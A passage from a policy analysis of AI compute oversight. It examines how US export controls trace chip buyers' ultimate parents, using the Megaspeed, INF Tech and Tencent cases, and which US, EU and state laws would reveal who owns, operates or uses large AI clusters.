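Public estimates are good enough for decisions that need only a rough picture of the industry. A government checking whether a duty on a few large companies would cover most of the world's compute can rely on the 71 per cent figure, because the answer would be the same even if the figure were off by ten points. The estimates also show which labs could cross a legal threshold. With the example cluster's chips and utilisation, a 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

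10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s) ≈ 32,000 chips

Even the low end of SpaceXAI's interval is 17 times that number, so all five labs could easily carry out such a run. The estimates can't show whether one of them did. OpenAI's interval is 934,000 H100-equivalents wide, enough for 29 such runs at once. No plausible improvement in these methods would reveal a single undisclosed run, so an official would need usage records from the provider or the lab.

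Outside estimates are even less useful for detecting a developer nobody is watching. Epoch AI can't identify the exact owners of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, much of which probably belongs to dozens of smaller neoclouds. A new lab with 32,000 chips would be using only 0.2 per cent of the compute in operation worldwide. But the neocloud that rented it the chips would know about the lab, which is the best argument for a know-your-customer duty that also covers smaller providers.

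The estimates are also too old to use in an emergency. The latest usage figures are for December 2025, five months before Colossus 1 changed hands, so an official who needs to know who is currently using a cluster has to call its operator.

A regulator could hardly fine Anthropic on the basis of a memo by OpenAI, but it could use an outside estimate to decide what to investigate. If OpenAI had reported 500,000 H100-equivalents for December 2025, less than half the lowest figure Epoch AI considers plausible, the regulator would have good reason to ask Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for their billing records.

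## Identifying the parent of a foreign buyer

US export controls are the main test so far of a rule that depends on corporate ownership. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company abroad if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country. The seller therefore has to trace the buyer's shareholders before shipping, often relying on foreign company registers that reveal little and a customer that may not want to help.

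### How the headquarters test works

On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated the test in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The test covers companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, which for this purpose include China and Hong Kong). In June, the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the test also applies to servers and other products that contain the chips.

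If a Malaysian neocloud wants to buy the 120,000 accelerators in the example cluster, the seller has to find out where the neocloud is headquartered and then trace its ownership up to its ultimate parent. If the parent is headquartered in Shanghai, the seller needs a licence even though the chips will stay in Malaysia. If the parent is headquartered in Singapore, the headquarters test requires no licence, even if a Chinese lab has a contract to use every chip.

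The guidance defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company", and hard cases depend on both. A company can have its registered office in Singapore while its directors work in Shanghai. The top of the ownership chain may also be a person rather than a company. If a Hong Kong resident owns a Singapore company through another company in the British Virgin Islands, the seller will find no Chinese company in the chain and will have to work out where the holding company is actually run.

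The bureau issued the guidance because exporters had begun to doubt that the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025, the Biden administration had moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. The bureau answered that the test is older than the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. That reading is reasonable, but sellers waited a year for it. The guidance also allows genuine data centre operators that otherwise follow the rules to keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, so it affects new shipments much more than existing clusters.

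### Lists of remote users and their parents

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, covers more than the buyer. Under the rule, the bureau reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. It previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them.

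To qualify, the exporter must give the bureau a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela. The exporter gets the names from the company that will receive the chips, or from another party that knows them. The exporter must also describe the recipient's know-your-customer procedures. If the recipient rents out computing capacity, it may not share models trained on the chips with users not listed in the application, unless the bureau agrees.

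This gives the government the names of some capacity users as well as the buyer, but only exporters who want the more favourable review for shipments to China or Macau have to supply those names. A Malaysian data centre that rented chips to Chinese companies, and had needed no licence to import them, did not have to provide such a list. The lists also cover intended users at the time of the application, so they can go out of date as customers change.

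Under the January rule, the bureau reviews a Chinese company's application on its merits if the H200s are for a data centre in Beijing, but the presumption of denial still applies if they are for the company's Malaysian subsidiary. A company that reports its Chinese parent is therefore worse off in Malaysia than in China, which gives it a reason to hide the parent or rent chips from somebody else.

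### Who owned and controlled Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore neocloud, is the best-known buyer whose ownership officials have questioned. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which found that Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

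Each registered owner would lead to a different answer under the headquarters test.

| Registered owner | Likely answer from the register |
|---|---|
| 7Road | Chinese parent, so a licence would be necessary |
| Huang Le Ltd. | Depends on where the holding company has its headquarters |
| Tan's Singapore company | Singapore parent, so no licence would be necessary |

The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023, the same month as the sale to Tan's company. The timing fits both an attempt to avoid the test and an ordinary reorganisation before a partnership with Nvidia, so it is weak evidence of either.

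Journalists found reasons to doubt the register. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reported that the address of Monster Investment, which Tan owns, was a co-working space whose receptionist could find no record of the company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that 7Road had ties to state-backed investors. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) went further, calling 7Road government-owned in a letter to the Commerce Department based on the newspaper's reporting. He also wrote that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that Tan lived in Shanghai.

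These are allegations, and holding companies with no real office are common. The claim about the executives matters most legally, because the test covers a buyer's own headquarters as well as its parent's. If managers run Megaspeed from Shanghai, the bureau could argue that it is a Chinese company regardless of who owns its shares.

The best evidence on who controlled Megaspeed is the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (November 2026), which describes Huang as the company's chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" at the time police investigated her in 2025. Her own company had sold its shares in Megaspeed more than a year before, so a seller that checked only the shareholders would have missed her. The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information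 to play down her role. This doesn't establish that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, since a chief executive can control a company without owning any of it.

Nobody has publicly explained who paid for Megaspeed's chips. The company had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025, it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, according to customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia.

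$4.6 billion ÷ $5.7 million ≈ 800 times its cash

$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $34,000 per chip

The Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) adds that Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024, while its revenue that year was about $294 million. Most of the money for this growth must have come from shareholders, lenders, suppliers or customers who paid in advance. Whoever provided it may well have had more say over the chips than the registered owner. In the Anthropic deals, outsiders could trace the lenders and guarantors through company filings. For Megaspeed, an investigator would probably learn more from the loan agreements and bank transfers than from another search of the share register.

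### Imports compared with installed chips

Bloomberg also reported a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the data centre capacity it could identify. Nvidia replied that it had inspected the sites several times and that all the chips were there. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

Several explanations could reconcile these accounts. Nvidia may have counted only the chips it knew Megaspeed had bought. Its sales records may also be incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* points out that most of Nvidia's data centre chips go through intermediaries. Some chips may have been waiting for installation. Cotton's letter mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Customs records can also count the same server twice if it enters Malaysia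 and later moves to Indonesia. Some chips may also have left for China.

Electricity use offers a rough check. The imports would need about 200 megawatts at the 1,472 watts per GPU calculated for CoreWeave in the previous section.

136,000 × 1,472 W ≈ 200 MW

More than half the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which uses more power, so the true figure is probably higher. If Megaspeed's sites could supply only 100 megawatts, at least half of the chips could not be running there at full power. The calculation would not show where the others were, so an investigator would also need serial numbers to compare with records from Nvidia, its resellers and customs.

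Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The result will be more convincing if the firm starts from those outside records, because a census based on Megaspeed's own inventory could miss any chip the company left out.

### The investigation and its results so far

The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a joint account of the case on 16 November. The table combines it with Singapore's account.

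| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own investigation into server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce requests Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US officials inspect Megaspeed and interview Huang |
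| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| February 2026 | Singapore police find insufficient evidence that Huang committed offences over the suspected false declarations, but warn her for the inaccurate information |
| November 2026 | Commerce adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist |

The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, and none have followed so far. Singapore has charged four people and four other companies in cases about servers. The companies are three members of the Aperia group and a firm called Luxuriate Your Life (Singapore Police Force, 2026). The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

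In December, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* described a separate US inquiry into whether Huang had acted as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors have not charged her with any crime (Faisal, 2026, *DOJ Probes Ex-Megaspeed Executive Alice Huang Over Alleged Foreign-Agent Violations, CBS Reports*). Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and says she left the company in August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

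The Entity List is a blacklist of foreign companies that need a US licence to receive controlled goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the listing rule as citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. The rule doesn't state that any diversion happened. Licence applications to supply Megaspeed with anything covered by US export rules now face a presumption of denial. After two years of investigation, the government stopped sales without having to prove that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent.

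Singapore's account also shows how hard it is to trace chips across borders. The suspect servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police needed records from the countries at both ends to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. The ministry complains that Supermicro, an American server supplier, gave limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were investigating possible false declarations under Singapore law. The two governments were therefore investigating overlapping facts for different purposes, and each held or could obtain records that the other lacked.

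### Nvidia as the judge of its customer

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. That December, Nvidia said that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The two positions are compatible, because a seller can cut off a customer as a precaution without evidence of wrongdoing. But the absence of Chinese shareholders doesn't show who financed or controlled the company. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, told the New York Times that Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives hesitate.

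A regulator cannot treat a chip seller's assurance about a foreign customer as independent, because the seller profits from the sale. A personal tie between an executive and the customer would add a second conflict of interest. Sellers could reduce the problem by making executives declare such ties and by giving the final decision on large foreign customers to someone outside the sales organisation.

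### INF Tech, Tencent and lawful renting

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips abroad without hiding anything. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, an American server maker, which sold 32 racks containing them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat then supplied the capacity to INF Tech. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had access to most of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka, owned by the Japanese company Datasection.

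Anyone could identify INF Tech and Tencent as Chinese without searching a company register. But the headquarters test applied to the companies that received the chips, and US rules at the time allowed those companies to rent computing capacity outside China to Chinese customers.

The amounts of compute were large enough to matter for AI oversight, assuming each Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and runs for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

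Jakarta: 2,300 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Osaka: 15,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The Jakarta cluster could support a training run above the EU's threshold, and the whole Osaka cluster could support one above the threshold in the revoked American order. Nvidia defended such rentals as a way to keep the world using American technology. Some security officials and politicians called them a loophole, since a Chinese lab that could not obtain the chips to train a model in Shanghai could train it in Osaka.

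### The November 2026 rule

The US government largely closed this gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a licence for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the listed countries. The rule applies the headquarters test to the company using the compute as well as the buyer. Arrangements like those in Jakarta and Osaka would now need a licence if the bureau considered the compute significant.

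The operator still has to know its customers' parent companies. A Chinese lab could rent through a Singapore company with a hidden owner, or through a reseller that doesn't pass on its customers' names. Tracing a renter's parent is no easier than tracing a buyer's, and the renter can change without any chips crossing a border. Under US export rules, a change of end use within one country can count as a transfer, so a new Chinese customer may create a licence requirement for chips already installed. The bureau would have trouble enforcing that requirement unless operators kept records of their customers and reported changes.

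The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying buyers and users that have US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. Exporters must report transactions that use the exemption. Under the old test, a buyer in these countries could receive chips without a licence if it hid a Chinese parent. Now a buyer whose parent is unclear needs a licence by default, so hiding the parent no longer avoids the requirement. Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia would have required licences under this rule, whether or not it had a Chinese parent.

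This design deals better with concealed ownership, but it creates more work because honest Malaysian and Singaporean companies also have to apply, and the bureau has to process their applications. It also covers only five countries. Japan is not one of them, so for an arrangement like Tencent's the government would still depend on the operator to identify its customer.

### The bills in Congress

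The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control foreign access to US chips over a network. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The new rule makes the bill less urgent, but there is still a case for passing it. A later administration could withdraw an interim rule much more easily than Congress could repeal a law. The bill would also regulate access itself, whereas the November rule controls the hardware that data centres receive. This matters for chips inside the United States, which never need an export licence but which a foreign customer can use over the internet.

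Opponents argue that more controls would drive customers away from American cloud companies and push Chinese labs towards Huawei's chips. A complete ban could also reduce oversight. When a Chinese lab rents from a provider that keeps good records, the US government has some chance of learning how much compute the lab uses. It would have much less chance if the lab moved to a data centre in China. This argument is strongest for small rentals and much weaker for a cluster that could train a frontier model, because knowing about a training run would not prevent it.

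Supporters have also proposed chip measures for the 2027 defence bill, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The best-known proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Cotton introduced in 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location and sellers to report credible signs of diversion. This could have helped in the Megaspeed case, where the dispute was partly about where the chips were, but would have added nothing in the Tencent case, because the chips were in Osaka as agreed.

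Nvidia objects to built-in controls, arguing that hackers could exploit them and that foreign customers would lose trust in American chips. These objections apply much more to a remote off switch than to a location check, though buyers may still not believe that a chip that reports its location can do nothing else. The proposals could also fail even if one chamber adopts them. The Senate's version of the 2026 defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, but Congress dropped the act from the final text.

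### What a headquarters test catches and misses

The headquarters test works well for companies that don't conceal their ownership. If Alibaba or Tencent buys chips through a subsidiary that appears in its annual report, any competent seller can identify the parent within an hour. Large listed companies answer to auditors and shareholders, so they cannot easily disguise a subsidiary worth billions of dollars. Under the test, they must apply for a licence, rent chips, or take the legal risk of using a front company.

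| Arrangement | Headquarters test for the buyer | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company buys through an open subsidiary | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A Singaporean holds the shares for a Chinese company | Licence probably needed, but the seller may not know | Licence needed by default in the five countries |
| A Chinese company owns 30 per cent | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed by default in the five countries |
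| A Chinese lab rents all the capacity from a Japanese company | No licence needed | Licence needed if the compute is "significant" |

A *nominee* owner holds shares on behalf of somebody else. A nominee doesn't change who the real parent is, so the legal duty may still apply, but the seller is unlikely to find that parent in the share register. Registers of beneficial owners should name the person behind a nominee, though they usually rely on what the company reports. A seller can learn more by asking who paid for the shares, who receives the profits and who can replace the directors. If Tan really owned and ran Megaspeed, bank records and board minutes should confirm it.

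Minority stakes create a problem even when every shareholder is publicly known. Suppose three Chinese companies each own 20 per cent of a Singapore neocloud and its founder owns the other 40 per cent. None of the three is the neocloud's parent, but together they can outvote the founder. Joint ventures can also make it hard to name a single ultimate parent. Indosat's largest shareholder, for example, is a joint venture between Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong.

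The US government has written a stricter rule for companies on the Entity List, but it is not in force. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company would automatically be subject to the list's restrictions if listed companies together owned at least half of it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In the example, the three Chinese shareholders' combined 60 per cent would be enough if all three were listed, but 40 per cent would not be if only two were. The rule also covers chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the second and third would both be restricted, even though the listed company's economic share in the third was only a quarter.

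50% × 50% = 25%

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. Until then, a new subsidiary of Megaspeed would not automatically fall under the restrictions on its parent. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) warns that buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so the list becomes less useful whenever the government stops adding names. Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List, reportedly owned about a third of Aivres, but that stake would not have brought Aivres under the Affiliates Rule even if the rule had been in effect.

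A company can control another by contract without owning any of its shares. A Chinese lab could lend a Singapore neocloud the money for its chips, reserve all the capacity for five years and obtain a right to take over the lease after a default. The neocloud's founder would remain its only shareholder. The November rule would apply once the lab used a significant amount of compute, but not necessarily to the loan or the unused right to take over the lease. If applicants for a licence had to name only shareholders, the lab would not appear on the form. For it to appear, they would also have to name whoever financed the chips, has reserved them or can take them over.

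## What current law makes companies report

Chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so US officials depend on other laws to learn who holds a large cluster. No federal rule in force requires anyone to report such a cluster. Frontier AI laws apply mostly to model developers, whether they own or rent their chips. The table shows who must report under each rule and which of the six kinds of control an official could learn about from the reports.

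| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Control it reveals | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster duty in Executive Order 14110 | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster, to the Commerce Department | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Legal title, physical operation | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Cluster reporting rule | The same parties and model developers, to Commerce | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Legal title, physical operation, workloads | Proposed in 2024, never final |
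| Cloud KYC rule | US cloud providers, to Commerce | A foreign customer's large training run | Right to capacity, workloads, shares in the customer | Proposed in 2024, never final |
| EU AI Act | Model developers, to the European Commission | 10²⁵ FLOP | Workloads | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Model developers, to the state and the public | 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Workloads | In force |
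| New York's RAISE Act | Model developers, to the state and the public | The same as California's | Workloads, shares in the developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US ownership register | Foreign companies registered in a US state, to the Treasury | Registration | Shares | Narrowed in March 2025 |
| Data centre disclosure bill (S.5054) | Data centres, to two federal agencies | 25 megawatts | None directly | Bill |
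| House cloud KYC bill | US cloud providers, to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | A customer linked to certain foreign entities | Right to capacity | Bill |

### Cluster reports under the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 came closest to creating a register of large clusters. Whoever acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its existence, location and computing power. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that both developers and compute providers answered it. Their answers are probably still the best federal record of who held large clusters, but they predate nearly all of the SPV deals described in earlier sections.

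The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have replaced the survey with quarterly notices. A company would have had to email the bureau if it planned, within six months, to acquire a cluster faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s or to carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the neocloud in the example cluster expected to receive its machines on 1 November, it would have had to include them in its notice of 15 July, giving officials three and a half months' warning.

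The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The proposal would have handled split ownership fairly well because it measured a cluster by its connected machines. If two SPVs had split the chips, as in the earlier example, the neocloud would still have come into possession of the whole cluster and would have had to report it. The same wording would have covered a guarantor that took over the machines after a default.

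It was much weaker on who else had an interest in the cluster. The bureau's list of topics for its questions included training plans, security, safety tests and the ownership of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not the owner of the chips, the lenders or the customers. The bureau could have added questions about them, but a company would have had no duty to disclose this information unasked.

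The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he issued a new order directing officials to look for actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025).

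The bureau had relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information to study the country's industrial base. That choice was controversial, but it means a future president could restart the survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing that part of the Act. The answers would be confidential unless the president decided that withholding them would harm national defence.

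### The proposed rule for cloud providers

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify every foreign customer and record its name, address, beneficial owners, payment details and the IP addresses it connected from. Providers would have kept these records until two years after the account closed. They would not have sent most of this information to the department, but would have given it a yearly description of their procedures and a report within 15 days whenever they knew that a foreign customer was arranging a sufficiently large training run.

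That report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the customer's ultimate beneficial owner. It would not have had to include the data centre's location, so an official could have learned that a foreign company was about to train a model on H100s without learning where.

Two of the department's worked examples resemble arrangements described in earlier sections. In one, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on hardware in a building that somebody else owns. The American company has to report even though it doesn't own the building. In the other, an American company buys shares in a foreign start-up and pays partly in computing credits. It also has to report if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use the credits for a large training run.

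The exemption for Americans was a bigger weakness. A provider could ignore the rule if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the shares. If four foreign investors each owned 24 per cent of a Delaware company run by an American, foreigners would own 96 per cent of it, but the provider could still treat it as American unless one of them had substantial control.

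The department stopped taking comments on 29 April 2024, the last event listed in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024). The proposal has a slightly better chance of taking effect than the cluster rule, because its identity checks also rest on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke when he revoked Biden's order. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that some chip export licences also still require customer screening.

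### Laws that apply to model developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents, and keep technical documentation that includes the training compute and time. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

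These duties don't require a developer to name the owner of the chips or the owner's lenders. They also apply only to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a lab that trained a model in Texas purely for its own research might have nothing to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some internal use. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of the law requires what large companies already said they did.

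New York's version adds a register of developers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

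The RAISE Act is also the only one of these AI laws that requires information about shareholders. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer has to list only owners of at least 50 per cent.

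That difference could matter soon. Google held roughly 14 per cent of Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to list Google if it filed as a private company. If Anthropic's shares are publicly traded when it files, it can leave Google out of the statement even if Google has sold none of its shares. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI may already be below the 5 per cent threshold, since $30 billion is less than 5 per cent of any company worth more than $600 billion.

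$30 billion ÷ 0.05 = $600 billion

These are also the developer's owners, who may have no connection to the chips. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of a frontier model or the reported information changes materially. If the SPV's lenders seized the example cluster and sold all 120,000 accelerators, the lab would not have to file a new statement.

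Illinois has passed a similar law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists independent audits among the main additions. An auditor who read a lab's cloud contracts could identify its compute providers, though an audit of safety practices might not need them.

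All three laws could lose much of their effect if Congress overrides them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override the laws, create a federal duty of care, and establish a power to block unsafe models.

### Company ownership registers

Registers of beneficial owners exist mainly to help governments fight money laundering. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 created the US register and originally required most small and shell companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control over them. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Now only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must report, and they need not name American owners.

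An SPV formed in Delaware therefore doesn't have to report its owners to the Treasury. Delaware's company records won't help much, since the state doesn't require a limited liability company to list its owners. The 2025 exemption came in an interim rule and the statute is still in force, so the Treasury could restore the wider reporting duty. An official should check for a final rule before relying on the interim one.

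The change probably weakened AI oversight less than it seems. The original rules exempted many large operating companies and investment funds, and the database was never open to the public. If the SPV in the example had filed, its report would have led to people who controlled the fund that held its shares. In the Apollo vehicle, that fund supplied about 2 per cent of the money. The change matters more for a shell company that rents compute, because its beneficial owner may well be the person an investigator is looking for.

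Anyone can search the British register of people with significant control, but only public agencies can use Singapore's central register of company controllers. Singapore's police could therefore look up the controllers Megaspeed had declared, while a chip seller trying to apply the US headquarters test could not. Neither register is designed to record a customer's right to use somebody else's chips.

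### The 2026 bills

Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act (S.5054) would create the broadest public record of large data centres. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts to report its water use, electricity use, backup power and some land-use information to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. Existing sites would report every year, and new sites would send estimates 180 days before opening. The agencies would publish the annual reports.

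Since the example cluster's computers draw about 153 megawatts, 25 megawatts would power a much smaller cluster.

25 MW ÷ 153 MW × 120,000 chips ≈ 19,600 chips

19,600 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The power threshold would thus cover clusters a fifth as fast as those in the 2023 order, and companies couldn't avoid it by dividing the chips between several SPVs. It would also cover data centres that do no AI work. The items to be reported under the bill don't include the owner of the chips, the tenant or the workload. They do include long-term power contracts, which might identify the buyer of the electricity, but that could be the property developer, the neocloud or the lab.

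The bill would cancel confidentiality clauses that prevent the required disclosures, which would help when a landlord or utility holds the information. Knowingly failing to report could cost up to $100,000 a day. But the bill does not say which federal agency would collect the penalties, so enforcement could depend on whether a state chose to enforce the law.

An EU energy rule covers part of this gap. Since 2024, it has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy data and the names of their owner and operator. Those names may not be enough to identify the owner of the chips or the tenant's customers.

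Warner's Secure AI Act (S.5061) would instead require developers to register frontier models with the National Institute of Standards and Technology and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. A June 2026 executive order already invites companies to provide early access voluntarily. The bill defines frontier models by their capabilities, so better algorithms wouldn't make the definition obsolete the way they can with a fixed compute threshold. The register would identify developers and their models but not compute clusters.

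The third bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and still under deliberation. The bill's full title suggests duties like those in the state laws, which produce information about developers and their models. Officials can't count on it for the names of chip owners or cloud customers unless its reporting provisions require them.

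Representative Josh Gottheimer's draft cloud KYC bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 11 January and without a bill number, would produce the names of foreign customers only. Providers would have to verify their foreign customers and send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity". The bill takes that term from the tax code, where it includes companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control.

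According to its title, the bill is meant to reveal whether such entities are training AI models in American data centres. Its text has no compute threshold and does not require providers to report training runs. The Commerce Department could add a threshold and a reporting requirement when it wrote the regulations, which would be due within 180 days. Otherwise, the agencies would receive customers' names without knowing whether they had rented ten chips or 100,000.

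These bills have the same 3 January 2027 deadline as the Remote Access Security Act, and King & Spalding think Warner's bills are unlikely to pass in their present form before then.

### What an official would learn about the example cluster

Suppose the example cluster is in Texas, the SPV is a Delaware company, and the lab is a private American company with more than $500 million in revenue that sells its models in New York, California and the EU. The next table compares the information an official would have under the laws that will be in force in January 2027 with what they would have if the two 2024 rules had also taken effect.

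| Kind of control | Laws in force in January 2027 | With the two 2024 rules as well |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | No report | A notice from the SPV |
| A lender's claim on the chips | A public lien notice, for someone who knows the SPV's name | The same |
| Physical operation | No report | A notice from the neocloud |
| Contractual right to capacity | No report | No report, because the lab is American |
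| Decision to start or stop a workload | The lab's name, its models and some of its compute figures | Advance notice of the training run as well |
| Influence through shares | The lab's large shareholders | The same |

Current law deals almost entirely with the lab. Company accounts may cover some of what it leaves out, but companies write them for investors.

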